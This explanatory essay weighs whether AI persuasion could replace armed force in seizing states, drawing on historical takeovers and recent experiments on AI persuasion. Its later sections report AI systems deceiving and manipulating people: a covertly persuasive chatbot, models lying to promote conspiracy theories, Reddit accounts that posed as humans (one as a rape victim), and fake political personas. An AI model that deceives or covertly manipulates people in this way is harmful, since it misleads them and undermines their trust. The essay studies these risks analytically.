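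The mayor could not find out how many Germans were behind these ten. The government had left, the bombing had wrecked communications, and the Yugoslav army was falling apart. But he was right that an army was coming. German armoured columns reached Belgrade in strength the next day.

Klingenberg misled the mayor about when the army would arrive, which gained him a night and perhaps spared the city some fighting. The story comes largely from the German side, which had good reason to make it sound heroic. Yugoslavia's armed forces capitulated on 17 April, after the German army had defeated them in the field.

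### Why targets should doubt a bluff

Any weak state can claim to be strong, so a sensible target ignores bare claims and gives more weight to costly signals, which are harder to fake. Slantchev adds that even a display that is not costly can convince if a weaker side could not have produced it. In the Middle Ages, a Muslim army besieging a crusader castle in Syria dug a tunnel under the keep and invited the defenders to inspect it. The defenders' engineers confirmed that the tunnel would bring the keep down, and the garrison surrendered.

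Slantchev also tells how Alexander the Great took the Rock of Sogdiana, a mountain fortress, in 327 BC. About two hundred of his men climbed a peak above it and planted flags. The defenders overestimated the climbers' numbers and weapons, and gave up. They had seen real soldiers, but only from a distance, whereas the defenders of the castle had been able to send in their own experts. Vuillemin's tour looked like an inspection, but his position was closer to that of the Rock's defenders, who could not examine what they saw.

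The political scientist Anne Sartori argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that states caught bluffing find it harder to make others believe them later, so states usually save their threats for issues they would fight over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful bluff gains a state 40 and an exposed one loses it 60 in later disputes. Bluffing is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60 percent. Concern about later disputes should restrain a state less if it wants a single large prize. If the victim loses its independence, it can't call the next bluff, though its neighbours still can.

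Unlike a bluff, adding real forces also improves a state's chance of winning if war comes. In Slantchev's basic model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total forces. If both sides have 10 units, each has a 50 percent chance. A state that adds 30 real units raises its chance to 80 percent (40 of 50 units). A state that only pretends to add them may persuade its opponent that the odds have changed, but its actual chance is still 50 percent. The real units also give the state more reason to fight, which makes its threat more believable.

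The same reinforcement matters less when both armies are large. If each side starts with 100 units, adding 30 to one side raises its chance of winning only to 57 percent. The Rhineland had no German soldiers beforehand, so even a modest force made a large difference. Within a few weeks that force had grown to about 100,000 men, and even a French government that knew its exact size would have found it harder to drive out than on the first day.

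Slantchev finds that bluffs about intentions can work. A state may mobilise so many troops that its opponent backs down despite knowing that the threat might be a bluff. In one of his simulations, with evenly matched forces, nearly 15 percent of the defender's threats are bluffs and none leads to war. But a bluffer in this model has to raise and pay for real troops. It hides its unwillingness to use them, as Soviet leaders may have done over Poland. Slantchev concludes that military coercion does not work "on the cheap".

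### When a bluff about strength can succeed

A short deadline helps a bluffer most. The mayor of Belgrade had two hours, while Khrushchev kept up his claims for four years, long enough for the United States to launch spy satellites. Poor intelligence helped in every case, though in 1936 the French misled themselves. The Germans and the Soviets also had some real strength, which made the invented part plausible and gave the target something to fear even if it discounted the inventions. A convincing AI-made fake could exploit a short deadline and poor intelligence, but it could not supply real strength.

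A bluff is also more likely to work if it demands little. Germany only needed France not to send troops in 1936, while Khrushchev wanted three powers to give up West Berlin publicly. Taking over a state means demanding even more, and for longer. Officials have to accept new ministers, and soldiers have to stay in their barracks for days or weeks, during which they will notice if the promised army never arrives. Quisling could not get most of his ministers to take office even with German troops in Oslo.

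None of these four bluffs won a whole state, and none of the takeovers between 1936 and 1981 described so far relied on invented force alone. Historians would probably have noticed afterwards if a government had surrendered to an army that did not exist, although they could have missed a bluff so successful that nobody exposed it at the time.

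## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares cases from 1938 to 1969. It leaves out East Germany in 1953 and Poland in 1981, where existing governments defended themselves. It also leaves out the bluffs, since none of them installed a government.

| Case | Coercive backing | Local allies | Takeover tried? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1938 | German army at the border | Fairly strong | Yes | Success |
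| Czech lands, 1939 | German army at the border | Hardly any | Yes | Success |
| Finland, 1939–40 | Invading Soviet army | A few exiles | Yes | Failure |
| Denmark, 1940 | Invading German army | Tiny party | No, Germany kept the government | Occupation |
| Norway, April 1940 | Invading German army | Tiny party | Yes | Failure within a week |
| Baltic states, 1940 | Soviet garrisons, more troops at the border | Very weak | Yes | Success |
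| Iranian Azerbaijan, 1945 | Soviet occupation | Fairly strong | Yes | Success in one region |
| Iranian Azerbaijan, 1946 | Soviet army back across the border | The same movement | Already in power | Collapse |
| Italy and France, 1944–48 | None | Very strong | No | Communists out of government |
| Finland, 1944–48 | Soviet base near Helsinki, army across the border | Strong | No | Communists out of government |
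| Eastern Austria, 1945–55 | Soviet occupation | Weak | No | Independent democracy |
| Yugoslavia, 1948 | Soviet invasion plans | Small faction | Yes | Failure |
| Beiping, 1949 | Besieging communist army | People close to Fu | Yes | Success |
| Hungary, November 1956 | Invading Soviet army | A few party leaders | Yes | Success |
| Czechoslovakia, early 1968 | Soviet exercises and threats | Minority of party leaders | Yes | Failure |
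| Czechoslovakia, August 1968 to April 1969 | Soviet occupation | The same minority, later Husák | Yes | Success after eight months |

Every successful takeover had an army inside the country, at its border or outside the city. This fits the claim that force is necessary but tests it only weakly, because none of the cases is a determined attempt with no army anywhere near. The Italian and French communists had no Soviet troops and did not attempt a takeover. Moscow tried and failed to change the leadership in Belgrade in 1948 and in Prague in early 1968, but its armies were not far away.

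Force was not enough. Quisling could not form a cabinet even with German troops in Norway, and the Soviet army occupied Austria for ten years without putting the communists in power. The strength of the local allies mattered less than one might expect. Italy's communists lost their ministries despite having two million members, while Estonia's had perhaps 150 in June 1940 and were soon running the country.

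### Hammond's 22 takeovers

*The Anatomy of Communist Takeovers* offers a larger sample, with 22 successes since 1917. They can be sorted by where the force came from:

- *A foreign communist army (12):* Outer Mongolia, Tannu Tuva (a small state between Mongolia and Siberia), Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, East Germany, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria, North Korea and Tibet.
- *A home-grown army (6):* Russia, Yugoslavia, Albania, China, North Vietnam and Cuba.
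- *An election (3):* San Marino, Kerala and West Bengal.
- *None of these (1):* Czechoslovakia.

The army was Chinese in Tibet and Soviet in the other eleven cases. Hammond argues that the first of these takeovers, in Outer Mongolia in 1921, set precedents for Eastern Europe after 1944.

The three elected governments are weak counterexamples. Kerala and West Bengal are states within India, and the Indian government removed Kerala's communist ministers in July 1959. San Marino is a tiny sovereign republic surrounded by Italy. A coalition of communists and socialists governed it from 1945 until 1957, when the coalition lost its majority and Italy backed its rivals. These communists won office, but they never controlled enough force to stop others from removing them. In *The Party in Uniform*, Perlmutter and LeoGrande (1982) make the stronger claim that no communist system of the time could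 have come about without armed force.

Most of the failures in Hammond's volume also involved armed communists, who lost to stronger opponents or, in northern Iran, lost their protector. These failures include Finland in 1918, Poland in 1920, Germany in 1918–23 and Greece in the 1940s. Two others come closer to subversion without an army. In both, the party spent years building influence and lost nearly all of it within months. In China in the 1920s, the communists joined the Nationalist party on Moscow's advice and worked from inside it, until Chiang Kai-shek turned his soldiers on them in 1927. Indonesia's Communist Party had about three million members in 1965 but no army. After a failed coup, in which the party's role is still disputed, the Indonesian army destroyed the party and hundreds of thousands of people died.

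The first of Hammond's eight lessons from the book is the importance of armed force, and the second is that every takeover except Cuba's happened next to an existing communist state. In *Vallankumoukset ja politologia*, a Finnish review, Susiluoto objects that Hammond never asks where the communists got their armed force. The objection is a good one for the six home-grown armies. Mao had to win over a great many peasants before he had soldiers, so persuasion helped create the force. The objection is weaker for the other twelve, because a foreign army doesn't need local recruits.

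A list of successes also can't show how often each method fails. Toma's *The Czechoslovak Communist Coup in the Sino-Soviet Dispute* counts 38 communist attempts to take power between 1917 and 1962, of which 14 succeeded.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed by an occupying Soviet army | 6 | 6 |
| Guerrilla or civil war | 10 | 5 |
| Armed uprising | 16 | 0 |
| Coup without violence | 3 | 2 |
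| Plebiscite | 1 | 1 |
| Election | 2 | 0 |

In these figures, peaceful methods succeeded more often than violent ones, in three of six attempts compared with 11 of 32, but two of the three peaceful successes are doubtful. Toma counts Cuba as a peaceful coup in 1961, two years after Fidel Castro's guerrillas had won their war. He counts Outer Mongolia as a plebiscite in 1945, when its communists had been in power for over twenty years. Without these two, Czechoslovakia is the only success in four peaceful attempts.

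The occupying army's perfect record is also overstated, because Toma lists military occupations separately and doesn't count those that ended without communist rule, such as Austria's, as failed attempts.

One of Toma's failures, Hungary in 1919, comes close to refuting the strong version of the claim. The Bolsheviks had sent Béla Kun home from Russia to found a communist party, and he took power in Budapest that March without a fight and with no Russian army in the country. The previous government had resigned because the victors of the First World War demanded more Hungarian territory. The Social Democrats then brought Kun out of prison and merged with his party, partly because they hoped for Russian military help. So a military threat caused the change, but it came from Kun's enemies. His government lasted 133 days, until the Romanian army defeated it.

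### Prague, February 1948

The communists had led Czechoslovakia's coalition government since winning the 1946 election, with Klement Gottwald as prime minister. They also held the interior ministry. By early 1948 they had about 1.5 million members, up from 27,000 in May 1945, but sample polls suggested they would lose votes at the next election.

In February the interior minister replaced eight police commanders in Prague with communists and refused to reverse the decision. Twelve non-communist ministers resigned in protest on 20 February, hoping to bring the government down. But the cabinet had 26 members, so Gottwald kept his majority and could legally stay in office. His party filled the streets with demonstrators and armed workers' militias, and the communist-led trade unions, with 2.25 million members, called a general strike. The defence minister, General Ludvík Svoboda, sympathised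 with the communists and kept the army from intervening. On 25 February President Edvard Beneš accepted the resignations and appointed the ministers Gottwald wanted.

Toma calls the method a pincer. Communist ministers proposed a measure, such as breaking up large farms, while party-controlled unions and peasant committees sent petitions and crowds to demand it. Other parties then had to give way or look like enemies of the people. The tactic also depended on Zdeněk Fierlinger and other pro-communist Social Democrats, whose votes gave the communists a majority.

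Toma doubts that Soviet power was decisive in the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948. He argues that Soviet power there was strongest in 1945, so if the communists had depended on it, they would have seized control before the Red Army left that December. But they had little reason to hurry in 1945, when they were growing fast and expected to win elections. Toma's own evidence also suggests that the Red Army's presence had lasting effects. He writes that Soviet support helped the communists dominate the new local councils and helped Fierlinger's allies build the Social Democratic party. The communists still held much of the power they had gained with the army's help when they took over in 1948.

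Czechoslovak leaders appear to have deferred to Moscow even without Soviet troops in the country. In July 1947 the government agreed to attend a conference on the Marshall Plan, then reversed itself within days because Stalin objected. Soviet troops were stationed in eastern Germany, Hungary and eastern Austria, and a Soviet deputy foreign minister arrived in Prague the day before the ministers resigned.

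In the 1960s, the Soviet and Chinese communist parties argued over the 1948 takeover in Prague. Moscow cited it as proof that communists could take power peacefully. Beijing replied that the Czechoslovak communists had won power by fighting in 1944–45 and had only defended it in 1948. Toma thinks Moscow was closer to the truth, since the communists were much weaker in 1945 than Beijing claimed.

Prague is the best evidence in Europe that a party can get most of the force it needs from inside the state. But it is not a clear counterexample to the strong version, because the communists commanded the police before the crisis began and Soviet armies were within reach. Finland's communists also had the interior ministry, but they had little control over the ordinary police or the army. That difference may have mattered more than how close Soviet troops were.

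### Yugoslavia and Albania

The communists of Yugoslavia and Albania had their own partisan armies, and Toma classifies both takeovers as guerrilla or civil wars. By the end of the war Tito had several hundred thousand soldiers, though the Red Army helped him take Belgrade in October 1944. No Soviet troops fought in Albania, where the partisans entered the capital, Tirana, in November 1944 as the Germans withdrew.

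Having their own armies also made the new governments harder to remove. Tito survived his break with Stalin in 1948, and Albania's government survived its break with Moscow in 1961. After the Soviet Union fell, communists still governed three of the six countries where they had won with a home-grown army (China, Vietnam and Cuba), but only one of the eleven where the Soviet army had brought them to power (North Korea).

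### How often interference works without an army

Most outside interference in politics is much less ambitious than a communist takeover. *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* (Levin, 2017) counts 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to help one side win a foreign election between 1946 and 2000, or about one in nine competitive national elections. The help raised the favoured side's share of the vote by about 3 percentage points on average. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) extends the data to 2014, increases the number of cases by 37.4 percent and finds no sign that the effect changed after the Cold War.

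In an interview for the Ralph Bunche Institute's *Inside Jobs*, Levin said that open interference, such as a public threat to cut aid, gains the favoured side about 3 points more than secret interference. Secrecy limits how much a foreign power can spend, and a threat can't sway voters who haven't heard it. Foreign powers also need a local partner who knows which voters to approach and how. In a country's first competitive election, the partner knows little more than the foreign power does, and the favoured side loses 6.7 points on average as a result of the help. Levin doubts that AI will change much, because making up a false story is easy and the hard part is knowing which one would move votes.

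These effects are estimates, and according to a review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, it is extremely difficult to separate foreign interference from everything else that affects how people vote. But if Levin is roughly right, outside powers have changed who governs a number of countries without sending troops. That probably doesn't refute the strong version of the claim, because getting a friendly candidate elected is different from controlling a state.

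Yugoslavia's election in 2000 illustrates the difference. The United States promised to lift sanctions if President Slobodan Milošević lost. Levin estimates that without American help his opponent, Vojislav Koštunica, would have missed a first-round majority, and Milošević could probably have stolen the election. Instead, huge demonstrations forced Milošević out. But Koštunica was a nationalist who had condemned NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, and the United States could not have dismissed him. A gain of three percentage points can also decide only a close race, and would not have won an election for the Austrian communists, who had 5 percent of the vote.

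Governments sometimes turn to soldiers when interference in an election fails. After Salvador Allende won Chile's presidency in 1970 despite American efforts to stop him, President Nixon told the CIA to remove him. The agency encouraged plots in the Chilean army, which overthrew Allende in 1973.

*Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke, 2018) studies attempts to replace foreign governments through coups, assassination, aid to rebels and election meddling. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the book, reports that the United States made 64 secret attempts and six open ones between 1947 and 1989. The secret attempts brought an American-backed government to power in 25 cases (39 percent), and the open ones did so in about two-thirds.

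The weak version of the claim would predict that gap, but there were only six open attempts, and if one of the successes had failed, their success rate would have been 50 percent. O'Rourke also finds that American leaders chose open action when the outcome mattered more, so they may have tried harder in those cases. Many of the secret operations worked through rebels or the target's own officers, so the 39 percent is not a success rate for persuasion.

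Washington's success varied with the target. Its first 18 attempts to overthrow hostile governments, mostly in the Soviet bloc, all relied on dissident groups and all failed. It did best against weak democracies that were its own allies. The Soviet army protected many of the hostile governments, but American allies had nobody to protect them from the United States.

Jill Kastner and William Wohlforth look much further back in their 2025 book on subversion between great powers, *A Measure Short of War*. According to Agbor's review, they mainly argue that strong states use subversion sparingly against each other because they fear escalation and damage to their reputations. In a profile with the same title as the book (Massari, 2026), Kastner says that great powers mostly limit themselves to propaganda and disinformation against each other, but go much further against weak states.

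Several of Kastner's examples fit the idea that persuasion complements force. In ancient Greece, attackers often bribed someone to open a city's gates, which was useful only with an army outside. Philip II of Spain encouraged Catholic plots against Elizabeth I of England, and sent the Armada in 1588 after they had failed. In the 1870s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck used bribes and friendly newspapers to encourage the French to keep their republic. Kastner thinks such methods can decide a close contest, but compares them to fertiliser, because nobody can be sure how much they contributed. The French were already divided over the monarchy, so Bismarck was helping one side of an even contest, much like the interveners in Levin's data.

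### Three objections to the pattern

Moscow may have put its armies where it most wanted control. The Red Army's position in May 1945 is a fairly good test of this, because it depended heavily on where the Germans had been. Leaving aside Yugoslavia, Soviet troops were in 13 of the places discussed earlier, and nine of these were under communist rule by the end of 1949. Of the five countries without a Soviet occupation (Finland, Albania, Greece, Italy and France), only Albania was under communist rule by then.

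But Stalin still chose where his troops stayed, and he readily withdrew them from Norway and the Danish island of Bornholm. The war had also weakened resistance to the communists. According to an essay on E-IR, an international relations website, a third of Poland's intelligentsia had died, and many leading democrats were dead or in exile. The war therefore caused some of what looks like the army's effect.

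Comparing the same country at different times helps with this problem. On 1 December 1924 about 300 communists tried to seize Tallinn, the Estonian capital, and the Estonian army crushed them within hours. In 1940 the party was weaker, but it came to power behind the Red Army with almost no fighting. Communist risings also failed in Germany between 1919 and 1923 and in Bulgaria in 1923, but communists ruled Bulgaria and eastern Germany after Soviet troops arrived. Much else had changed in twenty years, but local communist strength can't explain why the party succeeded in Estonia in 1940 after failing in 1924.

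The Comintern encouraged several risings in the 1920s, so the objection that Moscow held its parties back, as it did in France and Italy after 1944, does not apply to those cases. All 16 uprisings on Toma's list failed. They show that small armed groups lose to regular armies, but they are weaker evidence about patient subversion. China in 1927, Indonesia in 1965 and Prague in early 1968 are better comparisons for that. All three attempts failed, though three cases are limited evidence.

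Missing records are the hardest problem, and they could mislead in either direction. Unrecorded threats can make a forced change look peaceful. A foreign power may have captured a government so quietly that nobody noticed, which would make subversion look weaker than it is. Ryan Grauer, one of O'Rourke's reviewers, points out that secret operations were largely missing from the historical record until recently. Oxford University Press says that most of what we know about subversion comes from the Cold War, and from large powers acting against small ones. Those cases are the most likely to involve an unspoken threat, so we have the least evidence about states that had no strong neighbour to fear.

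### What the armies did

Force did five different jobs in these cases:

- *It disarmed the target's defenders.* Soviet officers did this to the Iranian garrisons in 1945, but Quisling still faced a Norwegian army in the field.
- *It protected the new government.* Pishevari had this protection in 1945 and lacked it a year later.
- *It kept rescuers out.* Germany's pact with Stalin removed the one power that might have helped the Baltic states. In France and Italy, Western troops did this job for the communists' opponents.
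- *It made officials expect defeat.* Hácha called resistance foolish before a German soldier had reached Prague, and Fu lowered his terms as he lost cities.
- *It held power once support had faded, or where there had never been much.* Kádár depended on Soviet troops in his first winter, and several East European governments fell in 1989 without their help.

A foreign army does not always have to do all five jobs. In Prague in 1948, the communists' own police and militias and a sympathetic defence minister did many of them. Persuasion is most likely to replace force in shaping officials' expectations, because a minister who wrongly believes that resistance is hopeless may resign just as quickly as one who is right. It might also discourage rescuers or convince soldiers not to fight. But protecting a new government and holding on to power after support has gone require people who will use weapons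 if someone resists.

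## What experiments show about AI persuasion

In most experiments on AI persuasion, members of the public state an opinion, chat with a model instructed to change it, and then state their opinion again. The effects are large compared with those of political advertising, and in 2026 AI systems beat expert human persuaders at this task. But a longer experiment that year found hardly any effect when people used a chatbot for their own purposes.

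### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot for eight weeks that argued against the user's existing view of one economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation that openly tried to change their minds.

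Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation in which the persuasion was open. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

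People mostly ask chatbots about things other than the policy, so it may seldom have come up. The result therefore doesn't show that people resist hidden arguments when they meet them. A propagandist could make the chatbot mention the policy more often, but users would then be more likely to notice.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer systems have since overtaken these models.

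The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
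| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | 13–14 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. A real campaign could paste in prepared text, but the rules stopped the debaters from doing so.

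In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else. Fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

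Reach limits the effect even more. If 5 percent of a country's voters agreed to a conversation like these, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.6 points at first, with about 0.1 points remaining by the following year. That is well below Levin's estimate of 3 points for foreign election interference, though that estimate is for votes rather than opinions on a policy.

Before this contest, Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, judged that the models were very good persuaders but probably not superhuman. That now looks too cautious for short text conversations between strangers, though it may still be right for persuasion in general. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also counts deception, mass persuasion and building relationships as persuasion, and places AI between the median person and the median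 professional. Linch bases this mainly on how little AI persuasion is visible in the world, and thinks gifts of less than a pound are weak evidence about larger ones.

### What makes a model persuasive

In December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, reported the largest set of experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The models ranged from a very small version of Alibaba's Qwen to Meta's Llama 3, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, all well behind today's best. In the last experiment, the average effects of the unmodified models ran from 8.6 to 11.8 points. Several things made a difference:

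- *Conversation.* Chatting with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5 the gain was 52 percent.
- *Facts.* Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive.
- *Training for persuasion.* The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind most, and sent that one. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open models, which anyone can download and modify.
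- *Size.* Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- *Personal details.* Information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

The researchers estimated that combining the most effective settings could produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

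Extra training made a small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A persuasive model is therefore much easier to get than an army, and even a small state or party could have one.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither conversation nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The much larger British experiments had nearly the same result for tailoring but found that conversation helps, and their evidence on conversation is stronger.

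### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, the settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

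The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims may start getting them wrong. In the contest with experts, the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested deliberate deception on 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Models free to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling a model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for it. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

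That last finding matters for a takeover because a false claim only has to be believed until the target acts. Hácha had less than five hours to decide, which would leave little time to correct it. Refusals by one company's model offer limited protection when a government can train its own.

### Voters and candidates

People hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models from 2024 and 2025 on more than 5,800 people before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked for a few minutes with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates.

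In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. This was about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Harris supporters who talked to a chatbot supporting Trump moved just over two points towards him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about ten points. Chatbots also strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them, but by less.

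In Massachusetts, about 500 people discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs with an AI, and their views moved by roughly 10 to 14 points. This suggests that AI is most persuasive on issues people have thought least about, though American voters in late 2024 had also heard an exceptional amount about both candidates. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift in candidate ratings remained weeks later.

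The chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even when instructed to be truthful. Nature Asia points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. They may have been warier than users of a secretly biased chatbot, but they were also paying attention.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that AI was more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Its 19,145 participants talked to seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

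### Signing a petition

People can change their opinions without changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter their names and email addresses. The models included GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Talking with one of the models for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

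The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign, though it still raised the signing rate by 16 points. Mixing all the methods raised it by 24. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

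This kind of mobilisation would help a movement that already has many sympathisers, such as the Czechoslovak communists in 1948, who needed people on the streets. It would have done much less for Quisling or Kuusinen, who had hardly any supporters to mobilise.

### Groups of AI-run accounts

The chatbots in these experiments try to persuade one person at a time through argument. In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* about "AI swarms", large groups of AI-run accounts that imitate public opinion. Each account would have a lasting identity and a memory. The accounts would join existing online communities, copy how people there write, and adjust their messages based on the responses they get, with little human supervision. Because they would all write differently, platforms could not find them by looking for copied text.

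A swarm could change people's beliefs about what *others* think. Someone who sees hundreds of apparently independent neighbours accept a new government may decide that opposing it is pointless, even if none of their arguments are good. This comes closer than a policy debate to producing the expectation of defeat that armies created. But the article is a warning about what the technology could do, and it doesn't measure how many people a swarm would convince.

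Evidence of real use is limited. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that an influence-for-hire business had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to run more than 100 fake political personas on Facebook and X. The business used Claude to decide when each persona should comment on, share or like a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that the accounts did better than 98 percent of human users. The accounts lied about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. The experiment shows that AI accounts can pass as people and persuade in a real community, although members of this one had asked for counterarguments. The accounts argued individually rather than imitating a crowd.

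Other political uses are better documented. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) lists 112 cases of AI-generated content, 58 of which misrepresented prominent politicians, mostly through faked video or audio. American campaigns experimented with AI text messages before the 2026 midterms, sometimes to persuade voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were superhumanly persuasive outside the laboratory, the effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. This is a good argument against dramatic effects but a weaker one against small effects, because a shift of one or two points would be hard to separate from everything else that affects an election, and those who run covert operations try to hide them.

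### What nobody has measured

No experiment has tested whether AI can persuade people to make a serious personal sacrifice. The actions tested include signing a petition, which takes a minute, and giving away part of a £1 bonus, which costs pennies. The actions that matter in a takeover are resigning from office, disobeying an order or staying at a post under a new government, and people can lose their careers or their lives for them.

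Officials and officers also differ greatly from survey volunteers, since they know more about the matter, have advisers and superiors, and can ask who is behind a message. In the contest with experts, AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). All the persuaders in that contest were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts. In Beiping, those who tried to persuade Fu included his daughter and friends.

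The AI in these experiments also rarely had an opponent, so participants usually heard only one side for ten minutes. A government that discovered a campaign against it could reply, warn its officials, block accounts and use its own AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most of this research relies on forced exposure and does not examine whether people see AI outreach as legitimate.

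None of these studies combined persuasion with a threat. Researchers could do so by adapting the survey experiment by Cebul and colleagues. Some participants would face a military threat, some would talk with an AI that urges them to yield, some would get both, and some would get neither. The results would help show whether persuasion is a substitute for force or a complement to it, at least in an imagined crisis.

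## Could AI persuasion replace force, or only make it cheaper to use?

In the takeovers between 1938 and 1969, armies disarmed defenders, protected new governments, kept rescuers out, made officials expect defeat, and kept the new governments in power after support had faded. AI persuasion could replace force in a particular takeover only if it could do the jobs that takeover needed. It is best suited to making officials expect defeat and least suited to protecting a new government and keeping it in power.

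### The army's jobs, done by persuasion

Officials' expectations depend partly on what they think their colleagues will do. Every member of a cabinet may want to resist, yet all may give in because each thinks the others already have. An AI that talked to each minister separately for months might create that impression without changing what any of them wanted. But ministers also meet, and a ten-minute conversation could correct the impression unless they had stopped trusting one another.

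Persuasion could also help keep rescuers out, because it only has to convince them to do nothing. Germany exaggerated its air power in 1938, which helped keep rescuers out. A foreign power can try to influence who governs a possible rescuer. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026) describes a campaign before the November midterms that American intelligence attributes to Russia.

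Persuading soldiers not to fight is harder, because a few who still fight can be enough to save a government. Suppose a persuader has an 80 percent chance of convincing each of a country's ten garrisons to stay in its barracks. If the garrisons decide independently, the chance that all ten stay is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. The odds are much better if one commander can decide for everyone, as Dzúr did in Prague in 1968. An invading army doesn't need every garrison to agree, since it can defeat the ones that fight.

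Protecting a new government means stopping people who are determined to remove it, and persuasion has already failed with them. Pishevari had newspapers and popular reforms, but these could not stop 37,000 soldiers.

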